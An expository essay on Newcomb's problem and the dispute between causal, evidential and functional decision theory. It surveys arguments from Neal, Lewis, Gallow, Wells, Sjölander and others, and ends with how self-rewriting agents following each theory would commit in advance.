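Perhaps nobody could face Newcomb's problem. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that no conceivable situation meets every condition the story seems to impose. In 2018, José Luis Bermúdez challenged those who take the problem seriously to describe a case in full and explain why a rational chooser would have the probabilities it requires. If nobody can do this, the dispute may rest on a story that doesn't make sense, and agents who better understood what is possible would drop the dispute.

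Neal answers the challenge with a predictor who sorts people into groups and knows roughly how often each group takes one box. Suppose 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. If the predictor always goes with each group's majority choice, he is correct for about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. He can make the two rates equal by predicting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and a random 14% of the larger one. His accuracy is then about 77% for both one-boxers and two-boxers, far above the 50.05% at which EDT starts to recommend taking one box.

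The predictor would have to mislead some early participants to collect these figures, which is one reason Neal doubts that anyone will ever run the game. In an experiment published in 1992, Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers, and 65% took one box. The program did not exist, but Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule based on those answers would have been right about 70% of the time. They chose the rule after seeing the same 40 people's choices, so that figure somewhat overstates its accuracy.

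EDT's recommendation depends on what the chooser knows. If she knows which group she belongs to and how often the predictor forecasts one-boxing for that group, her choice gives her no further evidence about the box, as with the philosophy student, and EDT recommends taking both. But the groups might depend on something she can't easily check, such as a gene variant or the volume of her brain. She can then know all the other figures and still be right to think that the forecast matches her choice with 77% probability. Neal admits that private knowledge is the biggest threat to such a case. For example, a chooser who thinks of a seemingly clever new argument for two boxes may doubt that the predictor anticipated it. So Mackie was probably wrong that the problem is inconceivable, but with this kind of predictor it arises only for someone who lacks some information. If she had that information,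 an EDT agent would take both boxes, as a CDT agent does.

Neal goes further and argues that she should take both boxes even without knowing exactly how her genes, upbringing or reading shaped her choice and the forecast. The reason is that she would take both if she did know, whatever the details turned out to be. On this account, people take one box partly because the causes are too many and too obscure to think about clearly. Shafir and Tversky found something similar in prisoner's dilemmas. Some people cooperated when they didn't know what the other player had done, although they would have defected if they had known, whichever choice the other had made.

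John Pollock gave a simpler example to make the same point. A single gene explains both the choice and the forecast, and a free test reveals which variant the chooser has. After the test, she should take both boxes whatever the result, so it seems that she might as well take both without it. Ahmed replies that she faces a different problem before the test, because her choice is then still evidence of what is in the box, and that anyone who assumes this makes no difference is assuming that EDT is wrong. Ahmed seems to be right. The two sides can accept every fact about the gene and agree about what she should do once she has the result, but still disagree about what she should do without it.

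### One prediction for a whole city

To make the causal reasoning easier to accept, Neal describes an impersonal version of the problem, in which the predictor makes one forecast for a whole population, such as the adults of Toronto. Participants know that either 80% or 20% of them would take one box, but not which. The predictor knows which, and he puts a million in every opaque box if most people would take one box and otherwise leaves them all empty.

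A chooser who thinks the two possibilities equally likely, and who regards herself as a typical Torontonian, should treat her own choice as evidence. If she takes one box, the probability that most people would do the same is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

EDT therefore values one box at $800,000 and both boxes at $201,000. CDT recommends both, since her choice doesn't affect the forecast.

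In the ordinary problem, one-boxers can point to their winnings, which philosophers call the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument. They can't do this in Toronto, where either everyone's opaque box has a million dollars in it or nobody's does. Either way, the people who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more than the people who take one, even though two-boxers expect to be poor and one-boxers expect to be rich.

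The argument works because it compares people within one city. Suppose the predictor runs the game in many cities of the same size, half with 80% one-boxers and half with 20%. Four-fifths of all one-boxers live in cities with full boxes, so on average a one-boxer gets $800,000 and a two-boxer gets $201,000. Neal notices a similar effect in prisoner's dilemmas, where cooperators can do better on average if some groups contain more of them than others, and replies that nobody controls which group they belong to. An evidentialist can agree with that and still prefer the act that would be a sign of living in a city with full boxes. This illustrates Sjölander's complaint that people rarely define good performance before they compare theories, and learning more facts about Toronto would not give them a definition.

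### When the chooser may be a simulation

Neal argues for taking two boxes when the predictor is modestly accurate. Statistics about groups could hardly predict choices with 99.99% accuracy, because a choice might depend on whether a certain memory surfaces or a pencil breaks. A predictor that accurate would need to simulate the chooser. Neal argues that even CDT then recommends taking one box, because the chooser assigns equal probability to being the real person and being the simulation, which Neal assumes would be conscious.

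If she is the real person, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the real box or leave it empty, so taking one box brings the real person $1,000,000. The expected causal gain from taking one box is

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

EDT also recommends taking one box, so the theories agree. Neal concludes that CDT gives the right answer against both kinds of predictor. In Neal's view, people who find one-boxing obvious against a near-perfect predictor are right about that case but shouldn't apply the same intuition to the others.

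The sum counts the real person's money even when the chooser is the simulation. If the chooser would care only about her own fate as a simulation, she has nothing to gain in that case, since the simulation presumably ends soon after she chooses. She should then reason as though she were real, so CDT again recommends both boxes while EDT recommends one. Neal thinks such indifference to the real person would be bizarre and possibly incoherent, because a person's identity changes from minute to minute, and someone who cared only about her present self would have no reason to care about her own future either. That may be true of people, but it is a claim about what an agent should care about, and learning how the predictor works wouldn't make a selfish agent less selfish.

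The predictor's method also matters to FDT. A predictor who only sorts people into groups has no model of the chooser's decision procedure, so Neal suggests that FDT might recommend two boxes in that case. Its followers would then earn no more than CDT's followers. They could reply that the forecast depends on what earlier participants did, and that those participants ran a similar procedure, but Neal finds this extravagant. If the predictor simulates the chooser, CDT already recommends one box and FDT adds nothing. Between these cases, there may be models accurate enough to share the chooser's procedure but too crude to be conscious, though whether there are depends on facts about consciousness that nobody yet knows.

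### Two copies with nothing left to learn

A case with an exact copy is a harder test for the view that the theories conflict only because facts are missing. In another version of the prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic programs, each can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself. The programs run far apart in identical simulated rooms, and whatever one does, the other does too, down to the doodles it draws on a whiteboard.

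CDT recommends taking the $1,000. Suppose the program is 99% sure that the other copy will take its own $1,000. It then values sending the million at 1% of $1,000,000, or $10,000, and taking the $1,000 at $11,000. Yet it knows that it will receive a million if it sends the million, so it should not expect to get $10,000 by sending it.

CDT gives a copy no reason to send the money, even if the copy doesn't know which one it is. Such uncertainty mattered in Neal's simulation case because the simulated chooser's act makes the real one rich, and the simulated chooser cares about that. Here each copy cares only about itself, and whichever one it is, sending the money costs it $1,000 and causes it no gain. If one copy had a blue hat and the other a red one, each would know which it was. Their choices might well still match, and then the two theories would still disagree.

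Neal defends defection in a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs between two embezzlers, Alice and Sue. Neal argues partly that Sue's choice is no better a guide to Alice's than to that of any other embezzler of her type, so the case resembles the impersonal problem. An exact copy is different because its choice matches this program's in particular. Neal does not say what a program should do, but thinks the right decision for an AI system may differ from the right one for a human. A further question is whether two identical runs of a program in identical surroundings would be two conscious beings or one. If they were one, its decision might cause both payments, and CDT could recommend sending the money, though the hats would presumably make them two beings again.

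### Whether the past has already settled the choice

The copies are deterministic, which is part of what makes them awkward for CDT. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, argues that an agent's beliefs about determinism should affect how it decides, and begins from a bet that Ahmed devised. An agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything that happens. It can raise its arm or keep it down, with these results:

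| | Past and laws rule out raising the arm | They don't rule it out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raise the arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Keep it down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

The agent can't affect the past or the laws, and raising its arm is $9 better in both columns, so standard CDT recommends raising it. But if the agent raises its arm, the past and the laws didn't rule that out, and it loses $1. If it keeps its arm down in a deterministic world, they did rule out raising it, and it wins $1. The agent knows this before it chooses. EDT recommends keeping the arm down, and Kment agrees with Ahmed that this is the only rational choice. The bet involves no predictor or copies.

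Kment nevertheless thinks that CDT is right about some Newcomb cases, and proposes a rule that combines the two theories. To assess an act, the agent should consider how things would probably turn out if it performed the act while everything its decision doesn't affect stayed as it actually is, assuming that the act is compatible with those unaffected facts. If those facts determine what the agent does, supposing that it performs the act gives it information about them, and it should assess the act with EDT. If they don't, it should use CDT. An agent that isn't sure should average the two assessments, weighting them according to how strongly it believes that the unaffected facts determine its act.

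Small weights can matter a lot. In the standard Newcomb problem EDT puts one box ahead by $979,000, and CDT puts both boxes ahead by $1,000. If those figures hold on the two assumptions, and EDT's assessment gets weight *d*, one box wins when

d × 979,000 > (1 − d) × 1,000

which means when *d* is above about 0.001. On this simple reading, someone who gives determinism a weight of only 1% should take one box. Kment's full account agrees with standard CDT about some kinds of Newcomb case and disagrees about others.

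Two people who both followed such a rule could disagree about which boxes to take because one knew more physics. Their disagreement would be factual, and a discovery about determinism could end it. A program that knew it was deterministic would presumably give EDT's assessment full weight and cooperate with its copy.

But a causal theorist doesn't have to accept the rule. She may believe in determinism and still take both boxes, on the principle that one should prefer an option that does better whatever the facts it can't affect turn out to be. Kment rejects the general form of that principle and defends a restricted version. Even if the causal theorist learned from physics whether the past determines her acts, that wouldn't settle which version to adopt.

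More knowledge brings EDT and CDT together when an agent can learn, before it chooses, about whatever links its act to the outcome, such as an urge to smoke or its place in the predictor's groups. It can also bring them together by revealing effects the agent had overlooked, as in the simulation case. The copied program has no overlooked effects to discover, and the link between its act and the other copy's is the reasoning it is still carrying out. Ahmed makes this point about two prisoners who deliberate in the same way, neither of whom can find out where that deliberation leads except by deciding.

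## The view that the dispute is about values, not facts

When learning does not remove the link between act and outcome, two agents can agree about every fact in Newcomb's problem and still choose differently. Supporters of each theory have tried to show that the other side is mistaken, and the best-known argument is that one-boxers tend to win more money. David Lewis, a two-boxer, concluded with regret in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that this argument could not settle the dispute.

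### Lewis's standoff

One-boxers taunt two-boxers with the question "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Lewis replies that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. Their opaque boxes were already empty, and taking one box would only have cost them $1,000. He agrees with Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who defended a form of CDT in 1978, that if a good predictor richly rewards people he expects to be irrational, irrational people will be rich. Lewis prefers the word "pre-reward", because the money is in place before anyone acts and taking one box does not cause it to be there.

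Lewis then asks whether one-boxers must accept this moral too. They would have to if a predictor could reward people he expects to choose irrationally by EDT's standards, so Lewis tries to describe such a predictor. This predictor announces that he will put in the million only if he expects the choice that EDT calls irrational, whichever that is. If EDT calls neither choice irrational, he will leave the box empty. He is as accurate as before, and the chooser knows it.

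Let m₁ be the chooser's probability that the million is there if she takes one box, and m₂ her probability that it is there if she takes both. As in Skyrms's model, EDT prefers one box when taking it raises this probability by more than 0.1 percentage points, so when m₁ > m₂ + 0.001. There are three possibilities:

| Her probabilities | What EDT calls irrational | What the announcement implies |
| --- | --- | --- |
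| m₁ < m₂ + 0.001 | Taking one box | m₁ is near 1 and m₂ near 0 |
| m₁ = m₂ + 0.001 | Neither choice | There is never a million, so m₁ and m₂ are both about 0 |
| m₁ > m₂ + 0.001 | Taking both boxes | m₁ is near 0 and m₂ near 1 |

In every row the last column contradicts the first, so the story is impossible. If the predictor announces a large reward for a choice, that choice becomes good news and is therefore rational under EDT. He could still enrich people who are irrational under EDT if he kept his policy secret. But two-boxers in Newcomb's problem can't say they were surprised, because they knew what to expect.

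Two-boxers and one-boxers can therefore go on disagreeing about whether the one-boxers' winnings prove a great deal or nothing. Lewis writes, "So it's a standoff". His proof uses only arithmetic and definitions that both sides accept. An agent with perfect logical competence could follow every step and remain on either side.

Some people suggested to Lewis that the reversed problem was possible. An evidentialist might think, "I'm going to do the rational thing, so there's almost certainly no million for me, so I may as well take both boxes." She would then be certain of taking both, m₁ would be undefined, and the contradiction in the first row would disappear. Lewis answers that someone who is still deliberating isn't sure what she will do. She must be unsure of her beliefs, her desires or the standard of rationality she will follow. In this case she is most plausibly unsure of the standard,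 so she can't assume that she will do the rational thing.

### Which counterfactuals should guide a choice

Lewis notes that the two sides rely on different kinds of conditional. One-boxers are impressed by "if I take one box, I will be a millionaire", and two-boxers by "if I took only one box, I would be $1,000 poorer than I will be after taking both". Both conditionals can be true, so neither side has to deny what the other asserts.

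The philosopher Terence Horgan argued in 1981 that one-boxers, like two-boxers, can state their case as a counterfactual, such as "if I took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and I would be a millionaire". Philosophers call this a backtracking counterfactual because it supposes that if the act were different, the past would have been different too. People often use such sentences, as in "if she had caught the 8:10 train, she would have set her alarm earlier".

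On a standard account, the counterfactual "if A were true, B would be true" is true if B holds in the possible situation that is most like the actual one and in which A is true. Suppose someone has taken both boxes and found the opaque one empty. A two-boxer keeps the past the same, and so judges that in the most similar situation where she takes one box, the box is still empty and the predictor has made a rare mistake. A one-boxer instead keeps the predictor's success the same, and so judges that the box is full in that situation.

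Ordinary language allows both readings, so the dispute is about which one should guide a decision. By 1985 Horgan was calling this a stalemate. A two-boxer can say that a chooser should hold fixed whatever she can't affect, and a one-boxer can say that she should act on the conditionals that will very probably turn out to be true and leave her rich. Each reason appeals mainly to people who already accept the reading it supports.

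### Two ways to count the winnings

A measure of performance could break the tie if both sides accepted it. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, presents the argument as a conversation between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. Their predictor is right 90% of the time. To remove the effect of luck, Erica imagines each of them playing many times. Her opaque box would be full in 90% of her games, and Chloe's would be full in 10% of hers. These are the average winnings per game, including what each would have got by choosing the other way:

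| | Erica's games (full 90% of the time) | Chloe's games (full 10% of the time) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take one box | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Take both boxes | $901,000 | $101,000 |

Erica and Chloe agree about every number in the table but make different comparisons. Erica compares her actual average of $900,000 with Chloe's actual average of $101,000, and one-boxing wins by $799,000. Chloe thinks a fair contest would give both players the same boxes, so she compares the figures within each column, where two-boxing wins by $1,000.

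Erica's comparison already favours EDT. As Wells points out in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, the average return on an act is its evidential expected value, so a causalist won't accept that rational people maximise average return. Chloe's comparison favours CDT just as clearly, because it gives the box the same chance of being full whichever act she considers.

Erica hopes that the long run will help, since after enough games each player's average winnings will almost certainly be close to the expected figure. But Chloe points out that the predictor could have made all his forecasts before the first game. If so, leaving money behind had no causal effect on how many full boxes Erica got.

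Erica also has to explain why winning more doesn't always count in a player's favor. In an earlier game with transparent boxes, a player called Fred saw the million and left the $1,000 behind. He won more than Erica, whose large box was empty, yet she agrees with Chloe that he made a mistake. Gibbard and Harper used this argument against one-boxers. Erica says that she and Fred faced different choices because they had different evidence, so their winnings can't be compared. Chloe could say much the same about a player with a full box and a player with an empty one, even if neither can see inside. Erica and Chloe would then be arguing about what makes two choices the same.

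Caspar Oesterheld, who devised the box seller case with Conitzer, argues in a post that there is no agreed metric for whether CDT or EDT performs better, even in a single problem. He suggests that finding one may be "decision theory-complete", meaning about as hard as solving decision theory itself.

### Judging a theory by whether its followers win

One could instead judge a theory by how its followers fare in general. In Yudkowsky's essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, a two-boxer says the predictor rewards only people with irrational dispositions, and that it is too late to do anything about that. Yudkowsky thinks a rational person should not end up envying others for their irrationality. According to Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, FDT's defenders apply this standard by holding that a pattern of behaviour is rational if it benefits the agent who has it, as leaving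 the $1,000 behind does in the transparent version.

Schwarz answers with a case where FDT's followers seem to do worse. A man is deciding whether to have children, knowing that they would make him miserable. He thinks his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he would probably never have been born, and he would rather live miserably than not at all. FDT therefore tells him to have children. Among the people who actually face this choice, followers of FDT have worse lives than followers of CDT. A defender of FDT could insist on also counting the people who would never have been born, so which theory's followers do better depends on whom one counts.

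A useful disposition may produce irrational acts. The essay *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* draws on Derek Parfit's arguments against David Gauthier, who tied the rationality of acts to the benefits of being disposed to perform them. In its example, a demon scans people's brains and tortures anyone who reasons above a minimal standard. Everyone would then benefit from reasoning badly, but their reasoning would still be bad. One-boxers can reply that the demon punishes a way of thinking, while Newcomb's predictor responds only to what people will do. They then need a general account of which problems are fair tests.

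Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, gives a recipe for constructing a problem case against any decision theory, which seems to show that every theory will sometimes be outperformed. One possible reply is that followers of different theories don't face equivalent problems in such a case. But as Skalse notes, this reply also affects how theories can be compared in Newcomb's problem. If a different chance of finding a full box makes two problems inequivalent, one-boxers can't use their winnings to argue for their theory.

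A tournament between computer programs would have a similar difficulty. EDT programs would do well if the organisers included many Newcomb problems, and CDT programs would beat them if the organisers sent many termite letters. Someone would have to decide how often each problem should come up.

Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, argue more generally that appeals to winning give very little guidance about what to believe or how to decide. They consider four things "winning" could mean:

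- Avoiding strategies that are certain to turn out worse than an alternative. Agents with very different beliefs and methods can all do this.
- Doing well in the long run. The usual results assume that an agent can observe how well it did and can always try again, which isn't true of irreversible decisions.
- Using what has worked before. Past success is a guide only if the same causes are still at work, and past success can't be the whole justification for believing that they are.
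- Giving the answers that seem right, such as refusing to pay in a blackmail case. This is an intuition about what to do, so it can't serve as an independent measure of performance.

*Winning isn't enough* concludes that people also need principles that they accept for reasons other than performance, such as Occam's razor, which favours simpler hypotheses. One reader of the paper defended the ordinary idea of winning by saying that a chooser should attend to which possibilities are real, given that her choice can rule some of them out. In Newcomb's problem, this suggests ignoring the case in which she takes both boxes and finds the million. A causalist can reply that with a 99% accurate predictor, this case is rare but real.

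### Changing how a whole population decides

Sjölander proposes measuring how well a decision theory performs by the average utility that would result if a policy-maker got everyone to follow it. The policy-maker can influence how people make decisions, perhaps through education, and wants average utility to be as high as possible.

Sjölander proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT on this measure, assuming that agents have correct beliefs about the quantities their theory uses and that a theory affects people's utility only through the acts it recommends. The smoking lesion problem can satisfy both assumptions, but Newcomb's problem may violate the second, because a predictor who studies body language or brain activity may detect which theory someone follows.

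Let Δ be the increase in the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing when the policy-maker imposes CDT instead of EDT. Imposing EDT costs each person the visible $1,000 but raises the chance of the million by Δ. Its average advantage is therefore

Δ × $1,000,000 − $1,000

CDT wins if Δ is below 0.001. If the predictor uses only people's age and sex, their choice of decision theory doesn't affect his forecasts, so Δ is zero and CDT wins by $1,000. If Δ is 0.5, EDT wins by $499,000. People who accept Sjölander's measure could settle their disagreement by studying the predictor.

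An evidentialist need not accept this measure, because it is causal. It measures what would happen if someone intervened to change people's theory. One could instead compare the people who already follow each theory. Suppose older people tend to follow EDT and younger people CDT. A predictor who used only age could then be quite accurate, and EDT's existing followers would be richer than CDT's, although converting anyone to EDT would cost them $1,000. The two sides therefore disagree about whether to choose theories by their effects or by what they indicate, just as they disagree about acts.

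A two-boxer can accept the measure and still take both boxes. If Δ is large, even CDT recommends that the policy-maker teach EDT before the predictor makes his forecasts, but it still recommends taking both boxes to someone whose box the predictor has already filled or left empty.

Sjölander also proposes personal decision theory, which tells each agent to do what would be best for that particular agent. In a population where smoking would benefit 60% of people and harm the rest, CDT as Sjölander defines it uses the average effect and tells everyone to smoke. Personal decision theory tells people who know how smoking would affect them to smoke only if it would benefit them. Sjölander says that for someone with such knowledge, it makes little sense to distinguish causal from evidential value. The theory also recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where an agent with fully correct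 beliefs about her own payoffs would in effect know what the opaque box contained.

### An equal chance to succeed

Wells accepts that winnings can be evidence of rationality, but only if the people being compared had the same opportunities. Suppose the $1 million depends on whether a reliable observer judged the chooser to have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and grows rich, while green-eyed Green takes both and stays poor. Blue is rich because of her eye colour, and she forgoes $1,000 each month by choosing badly. Wells thinks that one-boxers in Newcomb's problem are in the same position if the predictor looks for a feature of the brain that they tend to have.

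Evidentialists can point out that Blue knows the colour of her eyes, so EDT also advises her to take both boxes, whereas the chooser in Newcomb's problem can't see the relevant feature of her brain. Wells therefore needs a case in which EDT's followers do worse even though the opportunities are equal.

In that case, Newcomb Coin Toss, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. After the coin toss, a predictor forecasts which she will do and sets a light:

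| | Forecast: takes it for free | Forecast: pays $3,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheque in the box | Light on | Second coin toss decides |
| Invoice in the box | Second coin toss decides | Light off |

She can look at the light before she chooses, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

Paying $3,000 for a free box sounds foolish, but EDT recommends it whatever the light shows. Suppose the predictor is never wrong. If the light is on, paying guarantees that the box contains the cheque, for a gain of $3,000. Taking it for free leaves a one-third chance of the invoice:

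⅔ × $6,000 − ⅓ × $4,000 ≈ $2,667

If the light is off, taking the box for free guarantees the invoice, a loss of $4,000. Paying gives a one-third chance of the cheque and an average loss of about $3,667. So EDT recommends paying in both cases.

Eva, an evidentialist, can foresee all this. Before she sees the light, she values taking the box for free at $1,000 and paying for it at −$2,000. She knows that looking will lead her to pay for the box, so she spends $2,000 to avoid looking and then takes it for free. On average she loses $1,000 each time she plays. Casey, a causalist, takes the box for free whatever the light shows, doesn't pay to avoid it, and gains $1,000 on average. Both have the same chances on the coin flip. Wells gives up EDT, concluding that Eva is poorer because she decides badly.

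This is consistent with Lewis, who showed that nobody can announce a rich reward for whatever EDT calls irrational, because no single choice brings such a reward here. But it gives two-boxers a taunt of their own, based on average winnings, the one-boxers' favourite kind of evidence.

An evidentialist might blame Eva's losses on her inability to commit in advance to looking and then taking the box for free. Wells replies that Casey can't commit either and still makes money. A more promising defence uses Erica's rule that people's winnings are comparable only if they face the same choice. Once the light is on, for example, people who pay for the box do better on average than people who take it for free. Before anyone looks, Eva and Casey have different expectations about what they will do, so their options have different prospects. This defence is consistent, but it requires evidentialists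 to say that Eva's smaller total doesn't count against her, even though they have used Casey's smaller total in Newcomb's problem as evidence of a mistake.

### Wealth received and wealth created

Gallow's Chloe also looks for a better measure. She first proposes that a choice is irrational if the alternative would have earned more in the games the chooser can expect to face. This fails in a game with two doors, where a predictor who is right 80% of the time puts $100 behind the door he expects the player not to open. The player earns $20 on average whichever door she opens, and would have earned $80 on average by opening the other, so both choices are irrational by this measure. Chloe then tries judging players who choose at random by how they would do if nobody could predict them. She abandons this when Erica points out that the predictor is known to be able to predict them.

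Chloe ultimately judges a choice by how much it squanders, which is what the alternative would have earned on average in the chooser's own games, minus what her choice earned. She thinks a rational person squanders as little as possible. One-boxing squanders $1,000, because two-boxing would have added $1,000 to whatever the predictor provided. Each door squanders $60, so the player may open either. On this view, Erica is rich because of what the predictor left her, just as an heir can be rich without being a good investor.

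Chloe accepts that judging choices by how much they squander can leave her with less money. In another game, one envelope contains $20. The other contains $100 if the predictor, who is right 90% of the time, expected the player to take the $20, and nothing otherwise. Taking the risky envelope earns $10 on average and squanders $10, because the player could have had $20. Taking the $20 squanders $70, because the risky envelope would have earned $90 on average. Chloe therefore takes the risky envelope and on average makes half as much as Erica, who takes the $20. Chloe says that people sometimes end up poor because they are rational.

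Erica thinks that leaving the $1,000 behind deserves credit for the million because it is evidence that the million is there. Chloe credits a choice only with what it causes. To support this, she imagines that the predictor pays any million into the players' bank accounts the day before they choose. Leaving the $1,000 behind then adds nothing to the balance, and she thinks it would be strange if it mattered whether the million was in a bank or a box. Erica agrees that the two games are alike, but she would leave the $1,000 behind in both, and neither woman changes her mind.

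### Whether better reasoning could still settle it

An evaluative disagreement might eventually be resolved. A realist about rationality thinks there is a correct way to choose, whatever anyone believes, and that we might discover it through careful reasoning. For the realist, Lewis's standoff shows only that neither side has found an argument the other must accept. Wells seems to reason this way in asking what best explains the difference between Eva's and Casey's fortunes and concluding that one theory gives bad advice.

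Capable agents might fail to converge even if realism were true. They would need some way to recognise the correct norm, and it is hard to see what that would be without an agreed measure of performance. They would also need a reason to adopt the norm. Suppose a CDT agent facing Newcomb's boxes learned that EDT was the correct theory of rationality. It would still calculate that following EDT would lose it $1,000. It would change its choice only if it cared about being rational in that sense, or if the discovery altered how it reasoned.

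The essay *Decision Theory Anti-realism* holds that there is no well-defined fact about which decision theory is better, and that arguments about it resemble arguments about the best programming language more than disagreements about the chemical structure of benzene. Programmers can often settle such arguments once they agree on a purpose, such as speed. The chooser in Newcomb's problem already has a purpose, to get as much money as possible, but EDT and CDT differ about what it means for an act to serve that purpose. An anti-realist can therefore treat a decision theory as something like a basic preference, which an agent doesn't have for the sake of anything else and which new facts can't show to be mistaken.

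People argue about decision theories in a way they rarely argue about whether tea is nicer than coffee, and anti-realism doesn't make this pointless. Clifton and DiGiovanni say their position doesn't require realism and that in some sense anything probably goes, but they compare the situation to ethics. Someone who cares only about her neighbours can still ask why people further away should matter less, and may change her mind. She can examine her principles about decisions in the same way.

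Such reflection might show that one side's principles conflict with one another, which would give that side a reason to change even if no theory were objectively correct. The arguments so far have mostly led people to revise their theories without switching sides. Chloe gives up several proposals because they conflict with other things she believes, but she never doubts that she should take both boxes. Causalists have likewise responded to the box seller case with versions of CDT on which the agent declines to buy but still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

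Wells finds a more serious conflict within EDT. If Eva could ensure that she followed CDT throughout Newcomb Coin Toss, EDT would recommend that she do so. A theory may reasonably recommend against following it to someone who expects to become irrational, lose information or change her values, but Eva expects none of these. CDT also recommends committing to take one box before Newcomb's predictor examines the chooser. A causalist can explain that this commitment would change the prediction, whereas nothing Eva does affects the coin.

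Someone who thinks that a good theory should recommend itself might give up both CDT and EDT. *Coherent Care* describes decision theory as partly the study of what advice ought to persuade people. It argues against versions of CDT and EDT that simply act on the latest information, and holds that anyone who sees no appeal in UDT is missing something. An evidentialist could still deny that a good theory must recommend itself. She can say that Eva faces one choice before she sees the light and a different choice afterwards, and that EDT gives the right advice each time.

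## Agreeing on what to do without agreeing on why

CDT and EDT both sometimes recommend that an agent commit to acting against them, as in Eva's case. An agent that can rewrite its own code can do this by changing how it makes decisions. Agents that start from opposed theories might then choose the same boxes while still disagreeing about what makes a decision good.

### Rewriting before the scan and after it

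Suppose Newcomb's predictor will scan a program tomorrow and fill the boxes according to what the scan shows. The program follows CDT and can rewrite itself tonight. Because the rewrite would come before the scan, it would affect the prediction, and CDT takes that effect into account. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, CDT values becoming a one-boxer at $990,000 and remaining a two-boxer at $11,000. EDT assigns the same values to one-boxing and two-boxing, but the program reaches them by causal reasoning alone.

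If the predictor scanned the program yesterday, a rewrite can't change what is in the boxes. It would only make the program leave $1,000 behind, so CDT recommends against it.

An early rewrite is worthwhile even if the predictor isn't very good. As in Sjölander's comparison of whole populations, the rewrite only has to raise the probability of a one-boxing forecast by more than 0.1 percentage points. If the predictor looked only at who had made the program, the rewrite wouldn't change the forecast, and CDT would recommend against it even before the scan.

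People can try something similar by making up their minds early. Neal stipulates that the chooser in Newcomb's problem has ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, because thinking before then might influence the prediction. Neal also insists that someone who has already formed a view can reconsider it and reach a different one. So a person's early resolution is less dependable than a program's rewrite, because she still has her old reasoning, which favors taking both boxes once she is in front of them.

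### What a CDT agent turns into

Soares and Fallenstein apply this to the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. A CDT agent that expects to be copied gains by first turning itself into a cooperator, since the copy will then be a cooperator too. If it waits until after the copying, both agents can still rewrite themselves, but each now regards the other's decision as something it can't affect, so CDT recommends no change and both defect. The agent's preferences haven't changed, but it now works out the effects of its acts from a later moment.

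The agent doesn't have to prepare for each future case separately. According to Soares and Fallenstein, CDT recommends that an agent rewriting itself at time *t* do from then on whatever would have been best, judging by causal effects from *t*. The resulting agent, often called Son-of-CDT, takes one box if the predictor scans it after *t* and both boxes if the predictor scanned it earlier. An FDT agent takes one box in either case.

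The exception for earlier events can be expensive. In a case that Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail, a researcher has a virus that would cost him and a wealthy trading program $150 million each. He can release it and then demand $100 million to stop it, but he will do so only if he is confident that the program will pay. He has the program's original code and can use it to predict what the program will do, including how it will rewrite itself. Before he decides, the program has a chance to rewrite itself so that it never pays. If he foresaw that it would do this, he would not release the virus.

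A CDT agent turns down the rewrite. It assumes its present choice can't affect the researcher's forecast, and if he has forecast payment, refusing would cost it $150 million instead of $100 million. If it is sure that he expects it to turn down the rewrite, it would even pay $49 million to avoid being rewritten. It would see no more reason to rewrite itself before he got the code, because he reads the original version. An FDT agent refuses to pay because it treats his forecast as another result of its own decision procedure.

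Son-of-CDT also has no reason to cooperate with agents that its parent could never affect. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, by Oesterheld, describes a game for twenty people who think alike. Each can take $5 or give $2 to each of the other nineteen. Everyone gets $38 if they all give and $5 if they all take. If somebody is going to create the other nineteen players tonight by copying a CDT agent, the agent should commit to giving beforehand. If the other nineteen already live on distant planets, nothing the agent does tonight will affect them, so its successor takes the $5. Oesterheld thinks the universe is probably large enough to contain many such distant agents, and concludes that a CDT agent's commitments wouldn't lead it to cooperate with them.

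### What an EDT agent turns into

An EDT agent sometimes has reason to rewrite itself too, but its successor has different weaknesses. A successor built before the termite letter arrives would ignore it, but one built after the agent has read the letter would pay. A CDT agent's successor refuses in both cases. How a CDT agent rewrites itself depends on what it can still affect, whereas how an EDT agent does so depends on what it has already learned. If a predictor scanned an EDT agent yesterday but the agent hasn't seen inside the box, it still becomes a one-boxer, because doing so is good news about what the box contains.

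Finnveden argues in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* that an EDT agent's successor would not go on cooperating with every agent that resembles it. In one example, Alice and Bob each build a program that can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can build a program that never pays, or one that pays because its own choice is evidence that a similar program will do the same. She thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will build the second kind, but that her choice of program is no evidence about which one he builds or what it will do.

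Building the program that pays would therefore cost her $1 and give her no evidence of any gain, so she builds the one that never pays. Two programs that pay would have gained $9 each. Finnveden suspects that, in general, an EDT agent wants its successor to benefit the agents whose choices were correlated with those of the original agent. The argument assumes that the agents can't observe or predict one another. If Bob could see what Alice had built, she might do better with a program that cooperates.

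The successors compare with FDT as follows, where "earlier" and "later" mean before and after the rewrite. In the Newcomb cases, nobody has looked inside the opaque box.

| | CDT's successor | EDT's successor | FDT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Later scan by Newcomb's predictor | One box | One box | One box |
| Earlier scan by Newcomb's predictor | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Exact copy made later | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
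| Exact copy made earlier | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
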